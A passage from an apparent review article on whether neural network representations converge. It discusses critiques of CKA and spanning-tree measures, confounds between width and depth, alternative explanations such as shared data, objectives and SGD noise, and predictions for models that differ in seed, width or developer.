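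Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both the spanning-tree result and the loss of the CKA trend. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the spanning-tree measure mostly repeats the local one. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the number did not clearly grow with model size.

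They object to the CKA result because the correction itself can reverse a trend. The corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the highest score over all layers and c is the chance threshold. If s rises from 0.30 for a small model to 0.35 for a large one, while c rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.13. But c depends mainly on the layers whose activations vary in the most directions, which may not be the layers with the highest real similarity. For the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance and used the original preprocessing, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

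Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of test inputs. Shi and colleagues report that Koepke and colleagues saw it collapse on much larger test sets. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the same measure becomes a much finer test. The overlap was more stable when the number of neighbours grew with the test set. Models thus seem to agree more on broad groups of related inputs than on the exact ordering within them.

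None of these comparisons isolates width, so a trend with model size could have other causes. Within a model family, wider models are usually also deeper. Liu and colleagues estimate that the parameters of the Chinchilla models grow as width to the power 2.52. If parameters are proportional to width² times depth, a model twice as wide has about 43% more layers. They also note that growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to come mainly from added depth. Developers may also change the data, training length and learning rates, and they seldom disclose whether they used µP.

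### Other reasons for models to converge

Similar data is one alternative explanation. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that models share a sparse list of attributes for each object, such as "animal" and "furry" for a cat. Each model represents these attributes with its own directions and strengths, plus noise from imperfect learning. Models with the same lists would place the same objects close together, because close objects share many attributes, but the exact distances could still differ between models.

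The noise should be smaller for things that appear often in the training data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise is proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have 10 times as much noise. Greater width could also reduce noise, because attribute directions interfere less when there are more dimensions. In the 30 models they examined, the dictionary directions found by sparse autoencoders were closer to perpendicular in wider models. This would make wide models more alike even if they were not approaching a mean-field limit.

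Training objectives also matter. Shi and colleagues analysed a small, exactly solvable setting in which two models learn to recognize related pairs of inputs using different contrastive losses. With enough data, both models rank all distances in the same order, so they agree on every nearest neighbour. But one model learns the squared distance D, while the other learns 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is the temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.19, 1.26 and 1.73. The CKA therefore stays below 1 however much training data the models have. Using the same objective for both removes the difference. The proof covers only this idealized setting, and some results on trained networks contradicted the theory's predictions.

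A third explanation is the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In a linear network, the next layer's weights can undo a stretch of the hidden layer, just as an attention head's keys can undo a stretch of its queries, so most of the solutions with the lowest loss have different kernels. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) models SGD as minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the squared size of the gradient. It proves that the solutions with the smallest penalty all have the same kernel, up to an overall scale. This holds for every pair of layers, even in networks of different widths and depths whose inputs differ by an invertible linear map.

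The result requires only enough width to represent the target, so convergence between networks of different widths is not in itself evidence for an infinite-width limit. The result also assumes that training reaches the minimum of this modified loss and that the label noise does not depend on the input. Ziyin and Chuang list several factors that break the agreement between networks, including weight decay, different labels, extra information in one model's inputs, and training limited by the edge of stability. Most large language models are trained with weight decay, and they use Adam instead of SGD.

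In a linear autoencoder, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found that weight decay makes separate training runs agree. The two results are compatible because weight decay selects a single solution that depends on the inputs. Two seeds trained on the same data therefore match, but transforming the inputs changes the solution they reach. Both papers also show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay preserves some information about the initial weights. In the autoencoder, more data does not remove the resulting difference between seeds. This result is a theorem about a hidden layer of fixed width, so it doesn't contradict the averaging over initial weights in infinitely wide networks.

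### Predictions for seeds, widths and developers

Two frontier-scale models that differ only in their seed should be the most alike. If they train on the same data in the same order, the theory and the single-pass experiments predict that they will reach similar losses, make similar predictions on most inputs and have very similar kernels. They should differ most on rare inputs and features. This prediction is less certain if the training data repeats many times, because repetition greatly increased the variance between seeds in the smaller language models of Yang and colleagues.

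Early in training, a µP model and a wider version trained with the same recipe should have similar predictions and kernels after the same number of tokens. They should then drift apart, with the wider model learning more of the rare and difficult patterns. If each trains for its compute-optimal time, their rescaled loss curves should match, but the final models will differ in both width and the amount of data they have seen. The larger model will probably share the smaller one's common features and may also have features that the smaller one lacks.

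Models from different developers should represent broadly the same inputs as related, and this similarity will probably grow as the models improve. There is little reason to expect equal distances, matching kernels or the same individual features. The infinite-width theory does not predict how similar these models will be, because different data, objectives and optimizers lead to different limits. Low similarity between two developers' models would therefore not be evidence against the theory, and shared data could explain high similarity.
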